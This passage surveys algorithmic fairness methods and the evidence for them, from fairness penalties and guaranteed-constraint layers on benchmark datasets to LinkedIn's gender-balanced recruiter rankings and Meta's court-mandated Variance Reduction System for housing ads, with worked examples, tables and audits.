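| Information about sex in the predictions | 81.8% | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence (their own) | 83.3% | 2.4 | 2.3 |

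All five penalties nearly eliminated the parity gap but lowered accuracy by two to four points. Four of them also widened the equal opportunity gap, and three of those more than doubled it. A developer who checked only the measure in the objective would have missed this increase. But when Liu and colleagues used race as the trait on the same dataset, all five penalties reduced both gaps.

As accuracy rises, the parity gap stays small at first and then grows abruptly. On the Adult dataset, this jump came at about 82% accuracy with several penalties and at about 85% with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

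Small differences between methods are hard to interpret because the starting models often differ. The network without a penalty was 85.6% accurate in the sex test and 84.4% accurate in the race test. That 1.2-point difference is larger than the amount by which three of the five penalties reduced accuracy in the race test.

Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, re-examined earlier comparisons of fairness methods through thousands of model evaluations on several tabular datasets. They found that researchers had compared methods that were built on different underlying models and that enforced fairness to different degrees. To correct for both errors, they removed the fairness constraint from each model trained for fairness by choosing new group-specific thresholds, then measured the accuracy of the underlying model. This let them compare the methods from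 a common starting point. Adjusting the thresholds of an accurate model trained without a fairness constraint matched or beat every training-time method they could evaluate, at every level of fairness.

This is strong evidence against using elaborate training methods when the law and the data permit group-specific thresholds. When they do not, as in Google's case, a penalty may still be the best choice.

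### Accuracy and gaps on COMPAS

A developer may lack group labels even for training. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) guess each person's group from related inputs and penalise the correlation between the guess and the prediction. Their table for COMPAS compares this method with several others, using averages over five random splits of the data. The equalised odds gap is the difference between the two groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

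| Method | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap (points) | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.1% | 24.2 | 17.1 |
| Constraint using recorded race | 67.4% | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Penalty using guessed race | 67.8% | 13.0 | 13.2 (a related measure) |
| FairRF, which targets inputs related to race | 67.6% | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Adversarial reweighting of examples | 67.2% | 19.7 | 28.6 |
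| Synthetic extra examples | 60.1% | 20.3 | 15.1 |
| Removal of inputs related to race | 59.5% | 20.5 | 18.5 |

The best methods removed almost half of the equalised odds gap while lowering accuracy by less than one point. Deleting the inputs related to race, the most intuitive remedy, was one of the worst because it lowered accuracy by almost nine points and slightly widened the parity gap.

The penalty did surprisingly well with guessed groups, given how poor the guesses were. When one person is picked at random from each group, the guessing method ranks the pair correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Lin and Booth warn that errors in the guesses may limit the protection for real groups.

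### Image models and a well-tuned baseline

In the largest recent comparison, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tested 13 methods on seven image datasets: four of people, two of skin disease and one of birds. They used over 10,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips, much of it to tune each method separately for each dataset. They tuned the ordinary model just as carefully and picked the version that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each group.

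They then sorted each method's results by how each group's performance changed from that ordinary model, which makes levelling down visible. A direct penalty on the gap lowered performance for both groups on five of the seven datasets and did not improve it for both on any. The penalty did narrow the gap. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it raised the equalised odds score from 82 to 94 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%. The worse-off group's accuracy also fell, from 83.8% to 83.2%.

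Most of the specialised methods did no better overall than the well-tuned ordinary model. The most dependable improvement came from RandAugment, a routine technique that trains the model on randomly altered copies of each picture. On all seven datasets, Tan and colleagues classed it as harming neither group. On Fitzpatrick17k, a set of skin photographs, it raised the score on the main measure from 89.7 to 91.3, and the worse-off group's score from 88.4 to 90.2.

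The paper describes augmentation as improving both accuracy and fairness, but the gap in performance between groups widened on five of the seven datasets, usually by less than one point, because the better-off group gained more. This is close to the opposite of levelling down, which narrows the gap by worsening the better-off group's results. Whether augmentation counts as fairer depends on whether the developer cares more about the gap or about the worse-off group's results.

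Tan and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, without training them for the tasks. Larger versions were usually more accurate but not reliably fairer. The average gap in accuracy rose from 3.9 points in the smallest LLaVA-1.6 model to 7.3 in the largest, but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

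Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on Waterbirds, the bird dataset, but far fewer did so on pictures of people. Waterbirds contains no protected groups, and its "bias" is that water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Tan and colleagues therefore warn that papers relying on Waterbirds may overstate how well their methods work.

### Layers that guarantee a constraint

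Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, replace the search for a suitable λ with a "fairness layer" at the end of the network. The layer takes a batch of raw predictions z and returns the closest predictions p that satisfy the constraint:

minimise Σ(pᵢ − zᵢ)² subject to |average p in group A − average p in group B| ≤ ε

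Suppose ε is 0.1 and a batch has two people from each group, with raw predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 in group A and 0.2 and 0.4 in group B. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the layer must reduce the difference from 0.3 to 0.1. It lowers both predictions in group A by 0.1 and raises both in group B by 0.1. If one group were smaller, its predictions would move further than the other group's, because changing fewer predictions adds less to the sum.

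A developer could apply the same adjustment, called a projection, to a finished model. The layer also applies it during training, and the error signal passes back through the layer, so the network learns raw predictions that remain accurate after the adjustment.

One test used a model that estimates employees' hourly wages so that a company can find people it may be underpaying. The test split people into two groups by each of five traits, including sex and age, and ten constraints required the average error in each group to be almost zero.

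| Method | Constraints met | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Projection after training | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |

The layer met every constraint, and its error was about 11% lower than that of the only penalty that also met them all. Most of this advantage came from the projection, since applying it after training worked almost as well. These particular constraints refer to actual wages, so the method suits a review of existing pay but could not set pay for a new employee.

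On face photographs, models with the layer detected smiles with 81% to 92% accuracy, depending on the network, while models with a penalty scored about 50%, no better than guessing. But Troxell and colleagues required the groups' average raw scores to agree to within 0.001, which only a very large λ could achieve. In the Google researchers' census test, where a gap just below one point was enough, a penalty kept accuracy above 83%.

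The layer had the lowest error on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic datasets, depending on the batch sizes. It did worse than other methods on six to eight datasets where predictions also had to stay within a narrow range. Models trained with penalties often broke the constraint on new data, even with λ chosen on a separate validation set. In one setting, seven of the 11 violations were at least about seven times the permitted gap.

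The guarantee covers only average predictions, so groups with equal averages can still receive unequal decisions once a threshold applies. Like group-specific thresholds, the layer also requires each person's group at the time of use, and a person's result depends on who else is in the batch.

Combining batches that are each fair may produce an unfair result. Suppose group A makes up 90% of one batch, where both groups average 0.6, and 10% of an equally large second batch, where both average 0.2. Neither batch has a gap, but in the combined data group A averages 0.56 and group B 0.24. Troxell and colleagues advise keeping the group mix constant across batches. For small batches, they use a running penalty that rises when recent batches exceed the limit. This guarantees that the limit is met in the long run, but not in each batch.

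### When the cost is close to zero

In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reduced disparities substantially while barely changing accuracy. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, each of which could help only a limited number of people. They adjusted the selection by group so that each programme would reach a similar share of the people in need in every group.

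In the court example, each decision the correction changed went against a confident score of 20% or 80% and added 0.6 errors on average. The correction adds fewer errors per change in a programme that can help 500 of 10,000 applicants, because many applicants near the cut-off have almost the same score. If it replaces 50 people who each have a 40% chance of needing help with 50 who each have a 38% chance, the programme loses one correct selection on average.

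Accuracy is therefore likely to fall only slightly when many cases lie close to the cut-off, the correction can use each person's group, and the developer accepts a small remaining gap between groups. It falls further when the gap must be almost zero, or when the developer wants demographic parity between groups with very different underlying rates. Even when the loss is small, a correction that uses group membership treats some people with the same score differently.

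### Weaknesses in the evidence

Many of these comparisons rest on a few small, old datasets. Adult dates from the 1990s. COMPAS has 6,172 records in the version that Liu and colleagues used and 11,750 in the one that Lin and Booth used, so two results on COMPAS may not cover the same people. If a test set contains 500 people from each group who did not reoffend, and the true false positive rate is 25% for both groups, chance alone gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. When Lin and Booth reran FairRF on COMPAS, they obtained a gap of 13.0 points, against 16.6 in the figures they quote from its original paper. Many claimed improvements are no larger than this 3.6-point difference between two runs of the same method.

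Improvements may also disappear on new data from the same source. Tan and colleagues checked whether each method affected the two groups in the same way on the test images as on the validation images used to select the model. The direct gap penalty did so on only two of seven datasets, while RandAugment did so on all seven.

Biased labels are a more serious problem because they distort the measurement of bias. COMPAS records depend on which offences the police detect. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police detect every offender in group A and only half of those in group B. A perfect predictor of behaviour would flag 40% of each group. Measured against the records, its false positive rate would be 0% in group A and 25% in group B, and a penalty on that gap would make its predictions of behaviour less accurate.

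A penalty also protects only the groups specified in its formula. For example, a filter might wrongly flag 20% of white women and 20% of Black men but no white men or Black women. If the four groups are equally large, the filter wrongly flags 10% of each sex and 10% of each race, so a penalty on the gap between sexes or between races is zero. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) called this "fairness gerrymandering".

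Defining a subgroup for every combination of attributes helps, but the subgroups become small. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) divided Adult into eight subgroups by sex, race and family relationship, and penalised the information that predictions carried about the subgroup. With a strong enough penalty, the parity gap between every pair of subgroups fell below 20 points, which is a lenient standard. An equal opportunity penalty worked less well for the non-white subgroups, because that measure counts only people who earn over $50,000 and the data contain few such people in those subgroups. A penalty that equalised accuracy across subgroups made equal opportunity substantially worse.

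In a separate test with 20 subgroups, Monnier and colleagues reduced the summed parity gap from 1.10 to 0.19, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.8%. An older method reduced the sum to 0.02, but its accuracy was 76.0%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

Finally, a correction fits the data the developer tuned it on. In the court example, removing 18% of the flags in group A lowered its false positive rate from 33% to 27%, the same as group B's. Suppose the police later record more minor arrests in group A, and half of its harmless members receive the high score, up from a third. Removing 18% of the flags would then leave their false positive rate at 41%, while group B's stayed at 27%. A shift in the data can also reverse a gap, and the gap in Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model did reverse in live use.

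## LinkedIn's recruiter search and quotas in a ranking

The comparisons on public datasets favour adjusting a trained model's outputs by group wherever the law and the data allow it. LinkedIn made this kind of adjustment in a live product in 2018. Its Recruiter service lets employers search for candidates by criteria such as skill, job title and location, and returns a ranked list. Recruiters usually start at the top and may never reach the later pages, so a candidate's rank affects their chance of being noticed.

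LinkedIn's matching algorithms favoured men even though they did not use gender. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021) explains that the algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter, and that men often pursue new openings more aggressively than women.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn reordered recruiter search results, without changing the scoring model, so that the top of each list has the same gender mix as all the candidates who match the search. Google's researchers had instead built a fairness penalty into the training of their recommender. LinkedIn preferred post-processing partly because it can run after other rules have changed the list, for example by removing people who already work for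 the recruiter's company.

### The rule and the greedy algorithm

Let p be a group's share of the matching candidates. For every k, the first k results must contain at least ⌊pk⌋ and at most ⌈pk⌉ members of the group, where ⌊pk⌋ is pk rounded down and ⌈pk⌉ is pk rounded up. If 40% of the matching candidates are women and k = 7, then pk = 2.8, so the first seven results must include two or three women. For men, pk = 4.2, so the results must include four or five men.

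Because the rule applies at every k, the first three results must include at least one woman, and the first five must include exactly two. A quota that covered only the first ten results would let a program put all the women at the bottom of the page.

LinkedIn fills the list with an algorithm called DetGreedy, which makes one choice for each place:

1. If any group would fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring candidate from the groups in that position.
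2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

The table applies it to ten invented candidates, four of them women.

| Place | By score alone | After reordering | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 | Highest score |
| 2 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 | Highest score |
| 3 | Man, 90 | Woman, 86 | Women's minimum rises to 1 |
| 4 | Man, 88 | Man, 90 | Highest score |
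| 5 | Woman, 86 | Woman, 79 | Women's minimum rises to 2 |
| 6 | Man, 84 | Man, 88 | Highest score |
| 7 | Man, 82 | Man, 84 | Highest score |
| 8 | Woman, 79 | Woman, 75 | Women's minimum rises to 3 |
| 9 | Woman, 75 | Man, 82 | Highest score |
| 10 | Woman, 70 | Woman, 70 | Only candidate left |

On a page of seven results, the only change in who appears is that a woman who scored 79 replaces a man who scored 82. The page's total score drops from 618 to 615, or 0.5%. The loss is also about 0.5% on the measure that Geyik and colleagues use, which gives earlier places more weight. The man who scored 82 is affected most, because he falls from seventh place to ninth, behind two women with lower scores. The loss depends on how far apart the groups' scores are. If the woman had scored 50, the page would have lost 5% of its total.

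### More than three groups

With two groups, DetGreedy can always meet the minimums. The shares add up to one, so when one group has fewer places than its share, the other has more, and the two groups never need the same place. Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy can also always meet the minimums with three groups, but it can fail with four.

In the paper's example, two large groups each have a target of 40% and two small groups each have a target of 10%, and the best candidates come from the small groups. DetGreedy gives the first place to one small group and the second to the other. At the third place, the minimum for each large group rises to one (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, rounded down), but only one place is available.

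They offer three variants:

- DetCons gives a spare place to the group whose minimum will rise soonest. In the example, a large group's minimum rises at the third place and a small group's at the tenth, so the large groups get the first two places.
- DetRelaxed does the same, but when several groups' minimums will rise at the same place, it picks the candidate with the highest score.
- DetConstSort adds a candidate each time a minimum rises, then moves that candidate up past lower-scoring ones, as long as nobody drops below the last place that satisfies their own group's minimum.

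Only DetConstSort is proven to work for any number of groups. DetCons and DetRelaxed never failed in simulations with two to ten groups and a million ranking tasks for each number of groups. DetGreedy preserved the ranking scores best, and LinkedIn chose it because it was simple and gender had at most three categories. The simulations drew every group's scores from the same distribution, so they don't show how much score is lost when a model scores one group lower. Combining traits also increases the number of groups quickly. For example, two genders and three age bands make six groups.

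### The live experiment

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed reordered results to a random half of its Recruiter users and the original ranking to the rest. Hundreds of thousands of users took part. Results counted as representative if every gender met its minimum at every position in the ranking, and the share of searches with such results rose from 33% to 95%.

This standard is strict. If half the matching candidates are women, each successive pair of places must contain one man and one woman, and a random ordering of ten places would meet the standard only about 3% of the time. Some of the searches that failed may have done so by chance, and others may have put men at a disadvantage, so the 33% figure does not mean that two-thirds of searches were biased against women.

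A second measure, skew, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k results to its target share. In the table above, one woman in the first seven places gives ln(0.143/0.4) = −1.03, and two women give −0.34. LinkedIn took the lower of the genders' skews in each search and averaged it over all searches. For the top 100 results, this average rose from −0.259 to −0.011, so the worse-represented gender's share rose from about 77% to 99% of its target.

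Recruiters' use of the product did not change significantly. The paper gives the changes in messages sent to candidates and in messages answered positively only as "± 1%", with p-values above 0.5. LinkedIn then gave the reordered results to all Recruiter users.

A p-value above 0.5 means the measured change was smaller than about 0.67 standard errors. If positive answers had fallen by 1%, the standard error would have been at least 1.5%, and the 95% confidence interval would have spanned at least −3.9% to +1.9%. If the measured change was nearer zero, the interval could have been much narrower. Readers can rule out a collapse in use from this result, but they would need the interval to rule out a loss of a few percent.

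The totals also combine messages to men and women, so they would stay the same whether recruiters contacted more women and fewer men or skipped the additional women and kept scrolling until they reached the same men as before. LinkedIn could have distinguished these cases by counting the messages to women in each half of the experiment, but Geyik and colleagues do not give that count. They also report nothing about hires or job performance.

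### Who counts as qualified

LinkedIn treats everyone who matches a search as qualified for it. On that assumption, the rule approximates equal opportunity, because qualified men and women reach the top results at the same rate. Demographic parity would instead apply the gender mix of all LinkedIn's candidates to every search.

A match is only a rough sign that someone is qualified. Men list more skills at a lower level of proficiency, according to MIT Technology Review. Suppose 100 men and 100 women can do a job, but only 90 of the men and 60 of the women list the skill the recruiter searches for. Women then make up 40% of the matches, and the rule holds them to about 40% of the places, although they are half of the people who can do the job.

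The baseline may also be too generous to a group whose matching candidates are less qualified on average. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, describe their work at LinkedIn and argue that a fairness measure should not depend on how qualifications are distributed within each group. Their test amounts to calibration, which requires that men and women with the same score have equal outcomes on average, whatever the gender mix at the top of the ranking.

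By that test, ranking a woman with a score of 79 above a man with a score of 82 is justified only if the scores understate women's prospects. This is hard to judge from LinkedIn's scores because they combine a candidate's fit for the job with the chance that the candidate will reply, so the better engineer may score lower for seldom answering recruiters.

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) distinguishes equal treatment by an algorithm from the expectation that the whole product be equitable. LinkedIn had already added "diversity nudges" to Recruiter, as Thier (2022) reported in *Corporate America is still too male*. When a search returns an unbalanced pool, Recruiter shows the ratio of men to women and suggests other skills, locations or companies to include. These suggestions can widen the pool, which reordering the results cannot do.

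### Candidates whose gender is unknown

The rule needs a gender for each candidate, and LinkedIn infers it. Kaya and Bogers say in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) that the company uses first names and pronouns. LinkedIn told HR Brew (2022) that it does not tag individuals as male or female, to avoid misgendering them. The system that Geyik and colleagues describe must still assign each candidate to a category while it reorders a list, even if recruiters never see the category.

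Geyik and colleagues mention "other/unknown" as a possible third category but do not explain how the live search handled it. If these candidates form their own group, a list can satisfy the rule and still favour men. Suppose a pool is 50% men, 30% women and 20% unknown. The unknown group gets 20% of the places, but the search fills them by original score, so the bias the rule was meant to correct can persist within that group.

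### An outside audit

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, tested the search without LinkedIn's help. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates, whose gender they inferred mainly from first names. Their labels matched a hand check of 5,700 profiles 95% of the time.

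The worse-represented gender had an average skew of −0.360 in the top 25 results and −0.213 in the top 100, or about 70% and 81% of its expected share. Both figures are far from the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported in 2019. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, women were consistently the worse-represented gender.

However, a random ordering would also miss LinkedIn's figure. In the top 100, women's average skew was −0.10 in general searches and −0.09 in searches for specific positions, compared with −0.07 when Behzad and colleagues shuffled the candidates. The difference was larger in the top 25, where the skews were −0.25 and −0.14, compared with −0.11 for shuffled candidates. The audit is therefore good evidence that the lists did not follow the 2019 rule closely, but the evidence that women were disadvantaged comes mostly from the top 25.

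Rounding explains part of the first-page skew. If women are 10% of a pool, the rule permits two women in the first 25 places, which gives a skew of −0.22. Behzad and colleagues corrected for rounding and still found women clearly under-represented at the very top.

They infer that LinkedIn probably still applies some gender-aware reordering, because the imbalance shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since even in a random list the gender mix of the first k candidates approaches that of the whole pool as k grows. They also used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides people outside the account holder's network. LinkedIn may have balanced the full list, and hiding some people could have unbalanced it.

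Behzad and colleagues also repeated searches over five days and found an imbalance that isn't visible in any single list. Women dropped out of the top 25 more often than men, by about 7 percentage points. A rule that balances each list separately allows this, because it can replace one woman with another while keeping the number of women the same. Their race labels were too unreliable to support firm conclusions. LinkedIn has a similar difficulty, because only about 6% of its US members have told it their race or ethnicity.

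### From being seen to being contacted

Recruiters can partly undo the balance of a list by choosing which profiles to open. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported LinkedIn research in which recruiters were 13% less likely to open a woman's profile than a man's. If that held at every position in a list with 40% women, women would receive about 37% of the profile views.

Experiments suggest that the effect of a balanced list depends on the job. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, asked people to rank candidates they would recommend for hiring. Balancing the list by gender corrected the bias in some professions but had no effect in others, where people's own preferences persisted. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020), which covers DetGreedy itself, found that fair rankings generally raised the selection rates of under-represented candidates,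 but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

The largest recent study of recruiters at work comes from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal, which recommends candidates without a gender quota. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, recruiters could check a list of recommended candidates before doing their own search, or skip the list. The table gives women's chance of selection divided by men's, among everyone with a CV online.

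| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Top recommendations, before any recruiter's choice | 0.70 |
| Contacted when the recruiter skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Contacted through later searches, after checking the list | 0.88 |
| All contacted when the recruiter checked the list | 0.85 |

Recruiters on Jobindex reduced the algorithm's imbalance. Among the recommended candidates they viewed, they were about a fifth more likely to contact women than men. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from recruiters, whereas LinkedIn's search results show names and photos. This may be one reason recruiters behaved differently on the two sites. Kaya and Bogers suggest recruiters may be aiming for diversity, consciously or not.

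The higher ratio for recruiters who checked the list does not prove that checking it helped, because they chose when to check, partly based on the job's difficulty and industry. Recruiters also cannot be relied on to notice an unbalanced list. None of the recruiters interviewed for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) considered whether they could detect one on their own, and two believed that the order depended only on their search criteria. Jobindex does not know which of the contacted candidates were eventually hired.

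## Meta's housing advertisements and a legal limit on skew

LinkedIn chose its own rule for recruiter searches and reported the results itself. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, accepted a similar rule for housing advertisements to settle a government lawsuit. The settlement included numerical targets and an outside reviewer.

An advertiser on Meta chooses which people may see an ad, for example adults near a certain city. The budget rarely covers all of them, so Meta's delivery system chooses among them, favouring those it predicts will respond. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which ads reached audiences skewed by sex and race even though the advertisers' targeting was neutral.

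### The settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and in housing ads. It was the government's first case under that law to challenge algorithmic bias, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. The government objected to targeting options based on protected traits, to a tool that found users similar to a group the advertiser selected, and to the algorithm that delivered the ads. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. It agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to stop offering the similarity tool for housing ads. It also promised to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would narrow the difference between the audience eligible to see a housing ad and the audience that actually saw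 it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave the parties until December 2022 to agree on targets for how small that difference had to be, and would have lapsed if they had failed. After a short extension, they reached agreement on 9 January 2023, keeping the settlement in force until 27 June 2026.

### The variance measure

The settlement defines an ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that Meta showed the ad to. Meta compares the two in impressions, each of which is one display of an ad to one person.

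For each group g, let d_g be the group's share of the ad's impressions, and let e_g be its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the past 30 days. Then

variance = ½·Σ|d_g − e_g|

If men receive 40% of an ad's impressions and women 60%, against a baseline of 50% each, the variance is ½(10% + 10%) = 10%. Moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would bring it to zero. (This differs from the usual meaning of "variance" in statistics.)

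For race, the formula uses four categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Suppose their baseline shares are 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, and an ad's impressions split 12%, 17%, 62% and 9%. The differences are 8, 3, 12 and 1 points, so the variance is 12%.

The measure adds up percentage points, so an ad can pass even if it reaches few or no members of a small group. If Black users make up 9% of the baseline and none of them see the ad, while the other groups keep their proportions relative to one another, the variance is 9% and the ad passes a 10% limit. LinkedIn's skew measure, which divides a group's share by its target, would give an extreme value here.

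The baseline also depends on how much each group uses the platforms. If an eligible audience has 500 men who each saw 100 ads in the past month and 500 women who each saw 150, women received 60% of the impressions. The baseline is then 40% men and 60% women, and an ad delivered in that ratio has a variance of zero. Any skew in the advertiser's own targeting also enters the baseline, since an ad aimed at a mostly white area has a mostly white eligible audience. Meta limits this skew separately by not letting US advertisers target housing ads by age, gender or ZIP code, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

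The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed them in a letter to the court. By the end of 2023, among ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 91.7% had to have a variance of at most 10% by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. The targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions were slightly lower, at 90.2% and 80.1%. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions had no target.

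### How the system changes an auction

When a user reaches a space for an ad, Meta holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. This prediction can introduce skew, because if women have clicked on similar ads more often than men, the ad will have a higher total value in auctions for women.

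Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how engineers at Meta built the VRS. It is a form of post-processing that multiplies the bid by a number m:

total value = m × bid × estimated action rate + quality score

Suppose a housing ad has a bid of 10, an action rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.10. Its total is 0.30, so it loses to a rival with 0.36. With m = 1.5, its total rises to 0.40 and it wins. With m = 0.5, its total falls to 0.20.

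Meta uses one fixed multiplier to raise bids and another to lower them. It used past auctions to set the upward multiplier so that a housing ad would reach first place about 40% of the time, and it set the downward one so that an ad would drop to last place about 85% of the time.

A small neural network chooses between them without access to the user's sex or race. It receives the direction of the ad's current skew, such as "too few women", and a list of numbers summarising the user's activity. A separate model learns that summary from clicks on ads, also without sex or race among its inputs. The network can work only because people's activity gives clues to both traits. Such clues, called "redundant encodings", can also let a model discriminate.

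The training signal is also indirect, because Meta counts groups only in batches of impressions. Suppose an ad has reached too few women, and its next ten impressions go to seven women and three men. The reward for the batch is 7 − 3 = 4. The network gives each of the ten users a score, and training adjusts the network until their scores add up to about 4. Over many batches, it learns to give higher scores to users whose activity resembles that of the underserved group.

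Meta trains one network for sex and another for race, and raises a bid only if both networks' outputs favor raising it. Timmaraju and colleagues tested two versions of the system on live ads for two weeks. The version that could only raise bids reduced the share of ads with variance above 10% by 54% for sex and 30% for race. The other version also lowered the bid in all other cases, and reduced that share by 76% for sex and 54% for race. According to Imana and colleagues, the system now in use both raises and lowers bids.

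Lowering bids narrows gaps partly by withholding the ad from some people. Suppose an ad has reached too few women and too few Black users. Showing it to a Black man or a white woman would help close one gap but not the other, so the vote is split, and by the paper's description a split vote lowers the bid. The system therefore bids less for everyone except Black women, which makes the ad less likely to reach many people in the two groups it is meant to help.

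### Counting groups in private

To find the direction of the skew, the VRS has to count impressions by group. It takes sex from users' profiles. Meta keeps no record of users' race, so it estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and ZIP codes. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a ZIP code is home to 0.04% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. A person with that surname who lives there is four times as likely to be Black as white, so the estimated probability that they are Black is 80%. Meta assigns people to a racial group if the probability exceeds 50%.

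Errors in these estimates can hide skew. At the extreme, if the method sorted people at random, every ad would appear to have nearly the same racial mix as its baseline, and its variance would be close to zero no matter who saw the ad.

Meta also adds random noise to the counts, so that nobody can work out an individual's group from the totals. This technique is called differential privacy. Timmaraju and colleagues give the size of the noise for one common version, where σ is its standard deviation:

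σ² = 2·ln(1.25/δ)/ε²

Smaller values of ε and δ protect privacy more strongly. Meta has not published its values, but ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 would give a σ of about 9.7 impressions. Each batch receives fresh noise, and the relative error is larger for small ads, which makes their skew harder to measure and correct. If a batch contains 100 impressions, an ad with 300 impressions has a typical error of about 17 in each group's count, or 5.6% of the ad's total. An ad with 10,000 impressions has a typical error of about 97, or 1%.

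### What the reviewer could check

Meta had to report its coverage to an independent reviewer every four months. The reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent. The table gives coverage for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

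| Limit on variance | Target by April 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta's live test allows a rough estimate of how many ads would have exceeded the limits without the VRS. In early 2023, 12.4% of ads with at least 300 impressions exceeded the 10% limit for sex. If the VRS reduced that share by 54% to 76%, as in the test, the share without it would have been between 27% and 52%. The same calculation for race gives 35% to 53%.

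Guidehouse recalculated coverage from Meta's totals for each ad and got exactly the same figures as Meta. The match rules out mistakes in the final arithmetic but does not show that the totals were right.

Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it also ran simulated users and ads through Meta's process. The privacy noise raised average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and lowered coverage at the 10% limit from 96.0% to 85.3%. The variance formula ignores the direction of a difference, so when the true difference is small, random errors usually make it look larger. On average, then, the noise probably made Meta's results look worse than they were. It also made single results unreliable, with one ad's variance ranging from 2.9% to 26.3% in 30 runs on identical data.

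Guidehouse received no information on what the ads cost, and its data counted impressions instead of people. It also ran no test ads of its own, which Imana and colleagues consider a serious gap in the oversight.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues bought ads on Meta and ran each one twice, once with the VRS and once without. They turned the VRS on by labeling the ad as housing. Meta requires real housing ads to carry that label, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services.

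Imana and colleagues drew their audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience contained 30,000 people, a quarter of them from each combination of Black or white and male or female. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it reports their region. For the race comparisons, they therefore took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others, and inferred race from region. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. With six ads, two traits and three repetitions, they had 36 pairs.

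Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the VRS.

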